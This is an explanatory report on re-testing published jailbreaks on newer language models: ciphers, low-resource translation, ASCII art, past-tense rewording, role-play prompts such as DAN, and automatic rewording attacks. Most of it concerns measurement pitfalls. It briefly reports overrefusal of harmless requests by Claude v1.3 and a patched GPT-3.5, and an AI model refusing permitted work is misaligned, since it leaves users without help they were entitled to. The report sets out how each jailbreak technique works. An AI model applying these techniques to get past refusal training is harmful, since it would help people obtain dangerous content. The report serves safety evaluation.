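# Re-testing published transformation jailbreaks on newer language models

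## What is a transformation jailbreak, and what does it mean to re-test one?

A transformation jailbreak gets a large language model to answer a harmful request by rewriting the request according to a fixed rule. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use refusal training to teach their chat models to decline requests for help with, say, fraud or bomb-making. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to decline. Because a transformation jailbreak uses the same rule for every request, anyone who knows the rule can immediately apply it to a new request.

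Four well-known transformations date from 2023 and 2024. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, wrote requests in ciphers and character codes that the model could read. Two months later, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and translated the replies back. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ArtPrompt*, redrew only the words likely to trigger a refusal as ASCII art, which is pictures made of keyboard characters. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, made the mildest change, turning requests into questions about how people did the thing in the past.

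Each paper reported how often its rule worked on the models available at the time. Developers have since released newer models, so learning whether a rule still works means running it again on those. The result depends a good deal on the test setup.

### Why refusal training misses some rewritten requests

Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. They do this partly by showing the model examples of refusals and partly by rewarding answers that human raters would prefer. No set of examples can include every wording of every harmful request, so, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out, refusal training relies on the model to generalise from a few examples of each harm. The model often does, and it usually still refuses a harmful request that has simply been reworded.

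*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard explanation of the failures, mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, a large model learns during pretraining to read Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as plain characters, and instruction training carries over well enough that the model follows instructions written in it. Safety training probably contains nothing so unnatural, so the model never learns to refuse requests in Base64.

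Their experiment supports this. On 32 harmful requests in Base64, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not make sense of the input: 91% of its responses were unclear, and it hardly ever refused. This matters for any later test because a successor model (a later model in the same developer's line) may have better refusal training, which makes the jailbreak less likely to work, but may also read more codes, which makes it more likely to work. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not close the gap and could widen it.

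The account remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, so they could confirm it only indirectly, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. Researchers still use the account. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates it and adds that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in its data.

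The explanation that safety training neglected forms the model can read fits some transformations better than others. It clearly fits ciphers and Zulu. It fits ASCII art less well, because GPT-4 recognised only about a quarter of single characters drawn that way. Jiang and colleagues say their attack works because the model can guess the hidden word from the rest of the sentence. The past tense is even harder to call a neglected form, because it is ordinary English. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models treat questions about history as more benign, which would mean the gap in safety training has more to do with meaning than format.

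### A rule compared with other kinds of attack

Let R be a harmful request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe the attacker's general task as a search for a prompt P such that a judge rates the model's response to P as fulfilling R. Unlike other jailbreaks, a transformation jailbreak leaves little to search for, because the attacker computes P = T(R), where T is the published rule and is the same for every request.

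A hand-written role-play prompt leaves R in plain words and surrounds it with a story, typically one in which the model plays a character without restrictions. It exploits a different weakness, which Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, by setting the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Such prompts can also be reused, but each is a single recognisable text. Claude v1.3, which seems to have had training against harmful role-play, refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried. It also refused a harmless request in the same wrapping, which is called overrefusal and is a usual result of a blunt defence. Role-play prompts and transformations overlap somewhat, since Yuan and colleagues also surrounded their enciphered requests with instructions and examples.

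An optimised suffix also leaves the request intact. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) appended a string of tokens, often meaningless to a human reader, that a computer search had selected to make an affirmative reply more likely. The search uses the gradients of an open model and takes a lot of computation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report 500 steps of 512 queries each, or about 256,000 queries, for a 20-token suffix.

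An adaptive attack revises its prompts in response to the target's refusals. In one common version, a second language model reads the last refusal and rewrites the prompt to get past it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) ran this attack against Anthropic's models for up to 12 rounds. The final prompt need not follow any rule that someone could write down beforehand. The older papers use "adaptive" more loosely. Wei and colleagues, and later Yong and colleagues, call an adversary adaptive if it has a fixed set of attacks and succeeds on a request when any of them works. This is a generous way to count successes, and no prompt changes in response to a refusal.

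The fixed rule is worth tracking over time because it is cheap to apply. Yong and colleagues put the price of translation at two US cents per 1,000 characters. For the past tense, Andriushchenko and Flammarion left the rewriting to GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw little value in using a better model. Once the paper is out, transforming the thousandth harmful request takes no more thought than transforming the first. The harm a rule can do therefore depends heavily on its lifespan, the time from publication until it stops working on a developer's current models. A lifespan ends with a patch, which here means any change by the developer that lowers the attack's success, whether or not the developer aimed it at that attack. The definition has to be this broad because outsiders can see that a model refuses but seldom know why.

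### What a success rate counts

Nearly all the evidence comes as an attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that a judge counts as successful. The "or" hides a real difference. In the version that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out, the tester may collect up to K responses to each request, and the request counts as a success if any one of them passes:

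ASR = (requests with at least one successful response) ÷ (all requests)

Franco divides the number of successes by the number of attempts. One part of his study applied six fixed text rules to each of 7,826 requests, for a total of 46,956 attempts. If only one of the six rules works on a request, that is one success in six attempts in his figures, but a full success under the formula above.

The number of attempts matters as much as the denominator. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, p is 1% and 90 attempts raise the chance to about 60%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed 20 rewordings per request, so repeating their attack with only one should give a lower success rate, even on the same model.

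The judge is the person, keyword rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. Yong and colleagues read the responses themselves and sorted them into answers, refusals and unclear cases. A keyword rule counts any response without a stock phrase of refusal as a success. Most recent studies use another language model as the judge. Franco uses five, each from a different company, and requires at least four to agree. Judges also apply different criteria. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven attack studies and found that some checked only for refusal, some scored harmfulness, and others applied a company's usage policy. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured ASR. For translation attacks on three open models, Nguyen and colleagues got an ASR of 96.0% with a keyword rule and 2.7% with a model judge.

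An attack's ASR should also be compared with the ASR of the same requests without any transformation. Yong and colleagues' requests succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-4 in English, so nearly all of the success they measured in other languages was due to translation. If the untransformed requests sometimes succeed, part of the attack's apparent success is not due to the transformation.

Finally, it has to be clear which model the figure describes. Developers update a model without changing its name, so Wei and colleagues collected each model's data within six days to limit the effect. Testers can avoid the problem by using a snapshot, a dated, fixed version of a model that they can call again for as long as the developer keeps it running. The cipher, translation and ASCII-art papers all tested the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, gpt-4-0613, which gives later work a common starting point.

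### Frozen, regenerated and adaptive re-tests

A frozen re-test sends the original attack prompts unchanged. If the judge and the settings also stay the same, any difference in ASR comes from the model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this with optimised suffixes that other researchers had prepared on Vicuna, an open model. Under the same judge, the suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to the later GPT-4o. Ready-made sets of prompts make such tests easy. Huang and colleagues applied 11 methods to 60 questions to produce 660 attack prompts, which a tester could send to one model after another.

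A frozen re-test has a weakness: because the prompts are public, a developer can train on them, or on close variants, without addressing the transformation rule behind them. Nasr and colleagues make a related criticism of research on defences, where many teams test against fixed sets of prompts that once worked on an earlier model. They used adaptive methods to attack 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them. They tested proposed defences rather than successive commercial models, but in both cases a low attack success rate on old prompts is weak evidence of general robustness.

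A regenerated re-test applies the published rule again to produce new prompts. This is closer to what someone would do after reading the paper and deciding to use the jailbreak, and a fall in ASR means that the patch works beyond the published examples. How much the two tests differ depends on the rule. A simple cipher turns the same request into the same text every time, so regeneration produces new prompts only if the tester uses new requests. Past-tense rewording differs on each run because the rewriting model samples its words. Translation falls in between because the translation service changes over the years.

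New prompts introduce new sources of error. A clumsier translator or rewriter can lower the ASR even if the target has not changed. Nguyen and colleagues used the same four low-resource languages as Yong and colleagues, but with different models, fewer requests and a different judge, and they say they did not aim to reproduce the original scores. Their figures show how well the rule worked under their conditions, but can't be used to measure how much less effective it has become since 2023.

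An adaptive re-test starts from the published rule and lets the attacker change the prompt after each refusal. It is the hardest of the three kinds of re-test for a model to pass. A successful attack shows that the model can still be made to give the harmful answer, but it is weaker evidence about the rule, because the successful prompt may retain very little of it. The outcome also depends on the attacker's skill and budget. Franco had to replace his attacking model between two rounds of tests, so he cautions that his comparison of Anthropic's Fable 5 with its successor, Fable 5.1, is between two pairs of target and attacker.

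The tests are most informative when their results differ. If the frozen prompts fail but regenerated ones succeed, the patch covers little more than the known examples. If both fail but an adaptive attack succeeds, the developer has blocked the published transformation, but a determined attacker can still bypass the model's safeguards.

### The model and the product around it

People usually use a language model through a product. The product may include safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. Researchers mostly use the application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text directly to the model, or run an open model on their own machines. Testing the model alone measures how well its refusal training works. Measuring what a user could obtain requires testing the product, where an attack can fail even if the model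 would have answered.

The API does not guarantee access to a model without filters, however. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found input filters there when they tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. The filters blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense versions, so the rewording that got past the model's training also got past many of the filters. Wei and colleagues had foreseen this problem for encoded requests, because a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. They argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

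Blocking can also distort comparisons between models. Under one adaptive attack, Franco's ASR was 8.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5, but Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0% of the attempts and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. Among the prompts each model answered, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%. The lower overall rate is a real safety gain for users, but it is much weaker evidence about refusal training, because an outsider cannot tell whether the model declined or something outside the model blocked the reply.

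## When does a lower success rate mean that the attack has stopped working?

A fall in ASR is good evidence of a patch only if the rest of the test stayed the same. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a measured rate depends on the model but also on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumptions about the attacker and how the tester samples responses. Changing any of these other factors can change the rate even if the model is the same. Different people often run the re-test a year or more later, and they may change several factors at once.

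### Judges err differently on different models

Let α be the share of responses that really do fulfil the harmful request. Suppose the judge recognises a fraction TPR (the true positive rate) of these successes and wrongly passes a fraction FPR (the false positive rate) of the failures. The ASR it reports will then, on average, be

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can look different. In its example, the attack truly succeeds half the time on both models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But the judge produces more false positives on one model and misses more successes on the other, so the expected measured success rates are 60% and 46%. If the second model were the successor of the first, the attack's success rate would appear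 to have fallen by 14 points. The problem also occurs in practice. The paper cites a report that two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance, but rarely had this problem with other models.

The formula also shows that an attack that has stopped working (α = 0) can still have a reported ASR above zero, because the reported ASR then equals the judge's false positive rate.

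In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests for each. For the translation attack, they took the best result from four languages for each of the 150 combinations of request and model. A keyword rule counted 144 successes (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and a larger Qwen3 model, acting as a judge with the StrongREJECT benchmark's scoring instructions, counted 4 (2.7%). Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under the Qwen3 judge.

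Disagreement between judges does not show which one is wrong, so Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from Vicuna. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts these replies as successes, although they give an attacker nothing useful. But the Qwen3 judge was not always stricter. For DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, it counted 56 successes where the classifier counted none.

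Huang and colleagues measured judges' errors against human labels. They sent their 660 attack prompts to GPT-4o mini, discarded the responses that contained a refusal phrase, and labelled 330 of the non-refusals by hand. A response counted as a success only if the model had understood the request and answered it completely. They gave the same 330 responses to judges from earlier attack papers and benchmarks, and to their own judge, JailMeter, which extracts the relevant parts of a response before deciding. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report for each judge.

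| Judge | Accuracy | Responses it counts as successes, out of 330 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | 73 (22%) |
| JailMeter | 97% | about 74 (22%) |
| StrongREJECT benchmark | 81% | about 26 (8%) |
| HarmBench benchmark | 80% | about 112 (34%) |
| Keyword filter plus Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier | 78% | 0 |
| Past-tense paper | 69% | about 138 (42%) |
| JailbreakRadar benchmark | 29% | about 305 (92%) |

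Accuracy is a poor way to compare these judges because only 22% of the responses were real successes, so a judge that rejects everything is right 78% of the time. The keyword filter plus Llama Guard rejected everything. JailMeter's 97% accuracy probably also overstates how well it works, since the same team set the criterion, labelled the responses and built the judge.

The past-tense row is the most relevant to old published rates. The judge that Andriushchenko and Flammarion used would have reported nearly twice the true rate on these responses. The figures in their paper can't simply be halved, because the 330 responses come from eleven different attacks, exclude the plain refusals that are easy to judge, and were scored by a judge running on GPT-4o mini. But a later team with a stricter judge could report a large fall just by scoring similar responses differently. Huang and colleagues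 suspect that something like this happened in their own re-run of the eleven attacks, where some rates were far below those originally reported.

Judge errors can also hide the effect of a real patch. On these responses, the past-tense judge recognised 75% of the successes and wrongly counted about 32% of the failures as successes. If a patch cut the true success rate from 22% to 5% and the judge kept making errors at the same rates, the reported ASR would fall only from 42% to about 34%. The distortion would be smaller if the patched model refused outright.

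A judge's verdicts can change when the model behind it changes, even if its instructions stay the same. Huang and colleagues ran the StrongREJECT instructions on four OpenAI models of increasing ability. With GPT-5.1, the strongest, the judge found none of the 73 real successes. Anyone who reused the published instructions with GPT-5.1 would have concluded that every attack had failed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results for judges, mostly on attacks other than transformations. In its sample of 6,642 responses from four open models, all marked as successful by an automatic judge, human raters found only 1,437 harmful. Four other judges, tested on an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses, did little better than chance. They were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so even a panel such as Franco's needs checking against human labels.

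The paper proposes correcting the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct. But a tester has to measure precision separately for each model, because it falls when real successes become rarer. In the patch example above, the past-tense judge's precision would drop from 40% to about 11%, so using the old precision for the new model would leave its corrected ASR much too high.

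### More attempts raise the rate

Suppose that a rewritten request has a 5% chance of success each time the attacker tries it. Over 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, an original study that allowed 20 tries would report an attack success rate (ASR) of 64%, and a re-test that allowed one try would report 5%, even if the model had not changed.

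This formula can't reliably convert one published rate into the other, because the requests may differ in difficulty. An average of 5% per try could also mean that 5% of the requests succeed every time and the rest never do, so the success rate after 20 tries would still be 5%. Only the results for each request can show which case applies.

Published comparisons can give one attack many more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The first score was based on the best of 392 responses per request, and the second on a single response. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

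Repeated tries alone can account for much of an attack's success. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses highly random, 83% succeeded at least once. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for a single try. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect at an ordinary setting. None of their 50 unmodified requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B in one try, but half succeeded when each got 100 tries, as scored by the Qwen3 judge. From their own informal reading, they estimated about 42%. A re-test that gives an attack 20 tries should therefore compare it with the untransformed request sent 20 times.

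More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successes, and these errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on about 39.5% of requests after 50 tries each. In their 100-try experiment, the success rate under the keyword rule was 100%.

The success rate also depends on how the attempts are arranged. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first gave DeepInception one response per request and gave an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request five separate searches of up to five rounds each. The success rates were 64% for rephrasing and 32% for DeepInception. They then allowed DeepInception five responses and cut rephrasing to a single search of up to five rounds. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, and rephrasing's fell to 16%. Because rephrasing lost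 starting points as well as attempts, the experiment doesn't show how much of the reversal came from the number of attempts alone. They also did not repeat the runs, so the exact margins are uncertain.

### Requests, sampling settings and replies that are not answers

Some test sets contain requests that a model has no reason to refuse. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran are supposed to violate company policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, they judged only one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. The original study found that between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. An attack that has stopped working will still appear to work on a set like this, while switching to a set of plainly dangerous requests could lower the success rate even if the attack is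 as effective as before.

The mix of topics also affects the ASR. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 untransformed harmful requests to four small open models and found very different results for copyright requests than for the rest. Llama 3.1 8B complied with copyright requests 46% of the time, and its decision often changed between runs, whereas its responses to self-harm requests were almost perfectly stable. Adding or removing a block of copyright requests would therefore shift the overall ASR.

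Larsen mainly studied sampling settings. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and a seed fixes the sequence of random choices. Across four temperatures and five seeds, 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, switched at least once between refusal, partial answer and full answer. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% switched, partly because of small variations in computation and partly because the judge was inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single response matched the majority verdict on 20 responses 92.5% of the time. One response per request is therefore enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 5%, but a difference of a few percentage points between two such runs is little evidence of a real change.

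Temperature matters more when the attacker has many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the single-try success rate on Llama 2 stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 tries rose as the temperature went up. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed, but they gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and those requests then succeeded when tried repeatedly.

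Empty replies can raise or lower the success rate. A keyword rule counts an empty reply as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a trained judge that also counted outputs containing only special markers, such as an end-of-text marker, as successes until the researchers filtered them out. If the tester counts empty or blocked replies as failures, a faulty connection lowers the rate, as blocking did in Franco's test of Fable 5.

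The target may also fail to understand the transformed request. Vicuna, for example, tended to translate instead of answering, and GPT-3.5 Turbo struggled with Base64. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes had a lower ASR than larger ones because they could not follow a complicated attack and produced incoherent or off-target replies. This protects users for now, but the ASR may rise with a more capable successor. Testers can check for this by putting harmless requests through the same transformation. If the model answers those correctly and refuses the harmful ones, it has understood the transformation and the refusals are real.

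### What a result of zero can show

Suppose a re-test sends 100 transformed requests, once each, and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of seeing no success in 100 independent tries would be (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The test therefore rules out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. When none of n tries succeeds, the upper limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts.

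A 3% success rate per try still matters if an attacker can keep trying. If that rate applied equally to every request, at least one of 20 independent tries would succeed for about 46% of requests. Sending each of the 100 requests 20 times is not equivalent to running 2,000 independent tests, because tries on the same request tend to succeed or fail together. The upper limit on the share of vulnerable requests therefore stays at about 3%.

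Finding no successes also provides little evidence about small drops in an already low success rate. Kaur considers AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If none succeeds, the result is about 14 times as likely under a true success rate of 0.5% as under 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely under 0.05% as under 0.1%, which is very weak evidence for the lower rate.

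The strength of the evidence from a zero success rate also depends on whether the test would have caught a vulnerable model. Kaur describes a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time if a model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. A single failure of that procedure is nine times as likely if the model is safe. If the procedure succeeded equally often against both, a failure would not help to tell them apart. Re-testers can check their procedure by running it on the old snapshot where the attack originally worked. If the attack still succeeds there but fails on the successor, that is good evidence of a patch. If it now fails on both, the more likely explanation is a fault in the re-test, such as a poor translator or an overly strict judge.

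### Dating the end of a lifespan

Researchers don't test an attack every day, so they can only tell that it stopped working sometime between the last test in which it worked and the first in which it failed. If a paper published an attack in January 2024, and the attack worked in a test that May but failed in one in March 2025, it lasted between 4 and 14 months after publication. The relevant dates are those of the tests, which can be months earlier than the papers reporting them.

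Snapshots can narrow the range. If the model that resisted the attack in March 2025 was a snapshot from November 2024, the model had already changed by November, so the upper limit drops to 10 months. Testing the snapshots released in between would narrow the range further. This method can only date changes to the model itself, because the developer may have added filters around an old snapshot after releasing it.

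If the attack still worked in its latest test, we know only its minimum lifespan. If nobody has re-tested it, its lifespan is unknown, however old the attack is.

The last test in which an attack worked and the first in which it failed have to be comparable. An attack that worked in May with 20 tries and failed the following March with one may still work. The tester also has to decide what counts as failure before looking at the results. A sensible threshold is that the transformed requests succeed no more often than the same requests sent unchanged, with the same number of tries. Even if an attack fails by this standard on a developer's flagship model, it has not stopped working if it still succeeds on a cheaper current model, and a later successor may be vulnerable again.

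### What a re-test has to hold fixed and report

The table below lists the minimum requirements for claiming, based on a re-test, that an attack has weakened or stopped working. It draws on the recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues and on a longer list by Nguyen and colleagues of what to record, and adds the old model snapshot as a control.

| Part of the test | Hold fixed | Report |
|---|---|---|
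| Target | Access to the model alone, or to the whole product | Exact snapshots, including the old one that serves as a control, and the dates of testing |
| Requests | The same list for every model | The full list, and the ASR of the untransformed requests with the same number of tries |
| Attack | The published rule | Whether the prompts are frozen or regenerated, and which model or service rewrote them |
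| Attempts | The maximum number per request, and the rule for stopping early | Results for each request, with the ASR after one try and after the maximum |
| Sampling | Temperature, system instructions and length limit | All settings, and how much the ASR varies when the whole test runs again |
| Judge | The instructions, the underlying model and the score threshold | Error rates against human labels, separately for each target and attack |
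| Replies that are not answers | One rule for counting them | Separate counts of refusals, blocked or empty replies, and misunderstandings |

The old snapshot is often the hardest item to obtain. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because companies update or withdraw them without notice. If the snapshot is gone but someone saved its original responses, a tester can still score the old and new responses with the same judge, which removes one large source of error. Without the snapshot or its responses, a tester can measure how well the attack works now, but any comparison with the published rate mixes changes in the model with changes in the test.

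## How quickly did attacks fade as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were updated?

In 2023 OpenAI offered several dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the same time, so researchers could send the same attacks to older and newer versions of the same model. This is the closest the field has come to a controlled series. Both models have long been superseded, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Most of the attacks were role-play prompts, so the results apply only partly to transformations.

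### First signs between March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of both models on eight tasks, including answering sensitive questions. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of these questions in March and 5% in June. With a role-play prompt around the questions, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. The prompt still worked in June, but it had weakened considerably, raising the answer rate by 26 percentage points compared with 57 in March.

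A drop of 47 points is unlikely to be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues also measured how often a version gave a different answer when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

GPT-4 may simply have become worse at following instructions, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The June version often ignored a request to reason step by step, and its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Chen and colleagues suspect that weaker instruction-following contributed to many of the changes they saw. A role-play prompt is mostly a list of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely is harder to jailbreak even if nobody has improved its refusals. GPT-4's refusals probably changed as well, since it also answered fewer of the plain questions.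 GPT-3.5 answered slightly more of them (8%, up from 2%).

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive versions of DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known role-play prompt for ChatGPT. Older versions succeeded less often than newer ones, and the newest succeeded in all 200 attempts. The paper attributes this to OpenAI having begun to ban the patterns it knew. But users may also have become better at writing the prompts, and ruling that out would require testing the same prompts on old and new models.

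### The collapse on the November 2023 snapshot

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped them by similarity of wording. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups, combined each of these 55 prompts with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and sent each combination five times, for 107,250 attempts. They also drew 129 prompts at random from the smaller groups. They counted a response as a success if it answered the question instead of refusing or evading it.

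They then ran a frozen re-test on three snapshots of GPT-3.5:

| Share of attempts that succeeded | 1 March 2023 | 13 June 2023 | 6 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, no jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| 55 prompts from large groups, average | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| The best of those 55 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| 129 prompts from smaller groups, average | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
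| The best of those 129 | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

The June release made almost no difference, but the November release stopped most of the attacks. Of the 55 prompts from the large groups, 39 (71%) fell below a 10% success rate, including the ones that had worked best before. The smaller groups showed the same pattern, except that three of their prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Those three matter more to an attacker than the average does, because anyone who finds a working prompt can copy it.

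The success rate for plain questions stayed the same throughout, so GPT-3.5 had not become stricter about the questions themselves. The rate is high because the set includes topics such as political lobbying and financial advice, where the March snapshot answered 97% and 80% of the questions without any jailbreak. For fraud, it answered under 1%. By November, GPT-3.5 was about a quarter as likely to answer a question inside an old jailbreak prompt as one asked plainly.

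### The harmless sum

To find out what triggered the November snapshot's refusals, Shen and colleagues put harmless questions, such as "What is 1 + 1?", into the prompts that had stopped working. The model still refused, so the text around the question must have triggered the refusal. The researchers concluded that OpenAI may have added an unannounced safeguard against jailbreak prompts.

The system recognised such prompts, either because OpenAI had trained the model to refuse them or because it had placed a filter in front of the model. A patch can therefore end an attack without making the model any better at judging the request inside the prompt. Wei and colleagues had seen the same overrefusal in Claude v1.3.

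This recognition seems to have depended partly on the exact words. Shen and colleagues reworded the 55 prompts automatically, in several ways, and tested them again on the November snapshot. The average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The best result for a single prompt rose from 47.7% to 85.7% after changes to about a tenth of the words. Some of the increase may come from extra attempts, because it took seven to ten rewordings on average before one beat the original.

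The safeguard depended partly on wording, since small changes made some prompts work again. But it must have covered more than a list of banned texts, because even after rewording, the prompts did much worse on average than they had in June, and slightly worse than the plain questions.

### Fixed prompts faded, fresh rewordings did not

Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, tested the same three snapshots with questions and prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection. Takemoto tried each question with 24 fixed prompts and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate fell from 77.2% on the March snapshot to 66.1% on the June snapshot and 51.3% on the November snapshot.

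Takemoto also ran an automatic attack that rewords the question anew for each target, with up to 25 attempts. Its success rate stayed above 80% on all three snapshots. This is a regenerated re-test that is slightly adaptive, since the attack tries another wording after a failure but ignores the refusal's text. On GPT-3.5, the successful versions were on average only 2.5 words longer than the original questions, so they contained hardly any repeated text for a safeguard to detect.

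Shen and colleagues found that the fixed prompts succeeded 10.3% of the time in November, while Takemoto found 51.3%. Most of the gap comes from how they counted successes. Shen and colleagues averaged over all attempts, but Takemoto counted a question as a success if at least one of its 24 prompts worked.

The two studies also used different judges. Takemoto asked each plain question 25 times, counted it as a success if any attempt worked, and got 34.4% on the November snapshot. Shen and colleagues got 41.6% as an average over single attempts. More attempts cannot lower the rate on the same questions and the same model, so Takemoto's judge, which was GPT-3.5 itself, was probably stricter. The studies can therefore be compared on the direction of change in success rates, but not on the rates themselves.

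Takemoto's results by topic, again for the November snapshot, show where the old prompts still worked:

| Topic | Plain question, 25 attempts | 24 fixed prompts | Up to 25 fresh rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Fraud | 0% | 7% | 67% |
| Physical harm | 3% | 10% | 77% |
| Legal opinion | 87% | 100% | 90% |
| Political lobbying | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| All 13 topics | 34% | 51% | 81% |

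Much of the remaining success of the fixed prompts came from questions that GPT-3.5 would have answered anyway. The fixed prompts had nearly stopped working on the dangerous topics, even with 24 to choose from. The result was the same on a separate set of 50 harmful requests, where the fixed prompts had a success rate of 8% and the rewordings had a success rate of 80%.

However, the 80% figure may overstate the harm. Takemoto notes that repeated rewording can change a question's meaning, and the answer to a milder question is less useful to an attacker. A single automatic judge may not always detect the difference.

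### The switch of 16 February 2024

Many programs call a model by a general name, such as "gpt-3.5-turbo", instead of a dated snapshot, and OpenAI decides which version answers. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, the study behind the JailbreakRadar benchmark, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran biweekly tests of the models behind the general names for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues later re-ran, and collected one response to each attack prompt.

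On GPT-3.5, every attack except one became less successful on 16 February 2024, the day OpenAI switched the general model name from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024. The date therefore shows when OpenAI made the switch, not when it developed the patch. The November 2023 snapshot already refused most of the old role-play prompts, but the general name kept pointing to the June model for more than three months after the November release, so an attack could fail under one name and still work under the other.

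GPT-4 serves as a control because its general name pointed to the June 2023 snapshot throughout. Its results stayed much steadier than GPT-3.5's. If a change in the judge or the prompts had caused the drop on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 should have shown a similar drop.

Hand-written role-play prompts largely stopped working after the switch. Three automatic attacks still worked fairly well: the adaptive attacks PAIR and TAP, and GPTFuzz, which makes random changes to hand-written prompts. This agrees with Takemoto's finding that attacks that produce new text for each target outlast those that repeat old text.

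In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) ran the same three automatic attacks on successive snapshots. They report that the November version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better, but did worse than both the June and January versions when given misleading inputs in classification tasks or asked to choose between a correct and a made-up answer.

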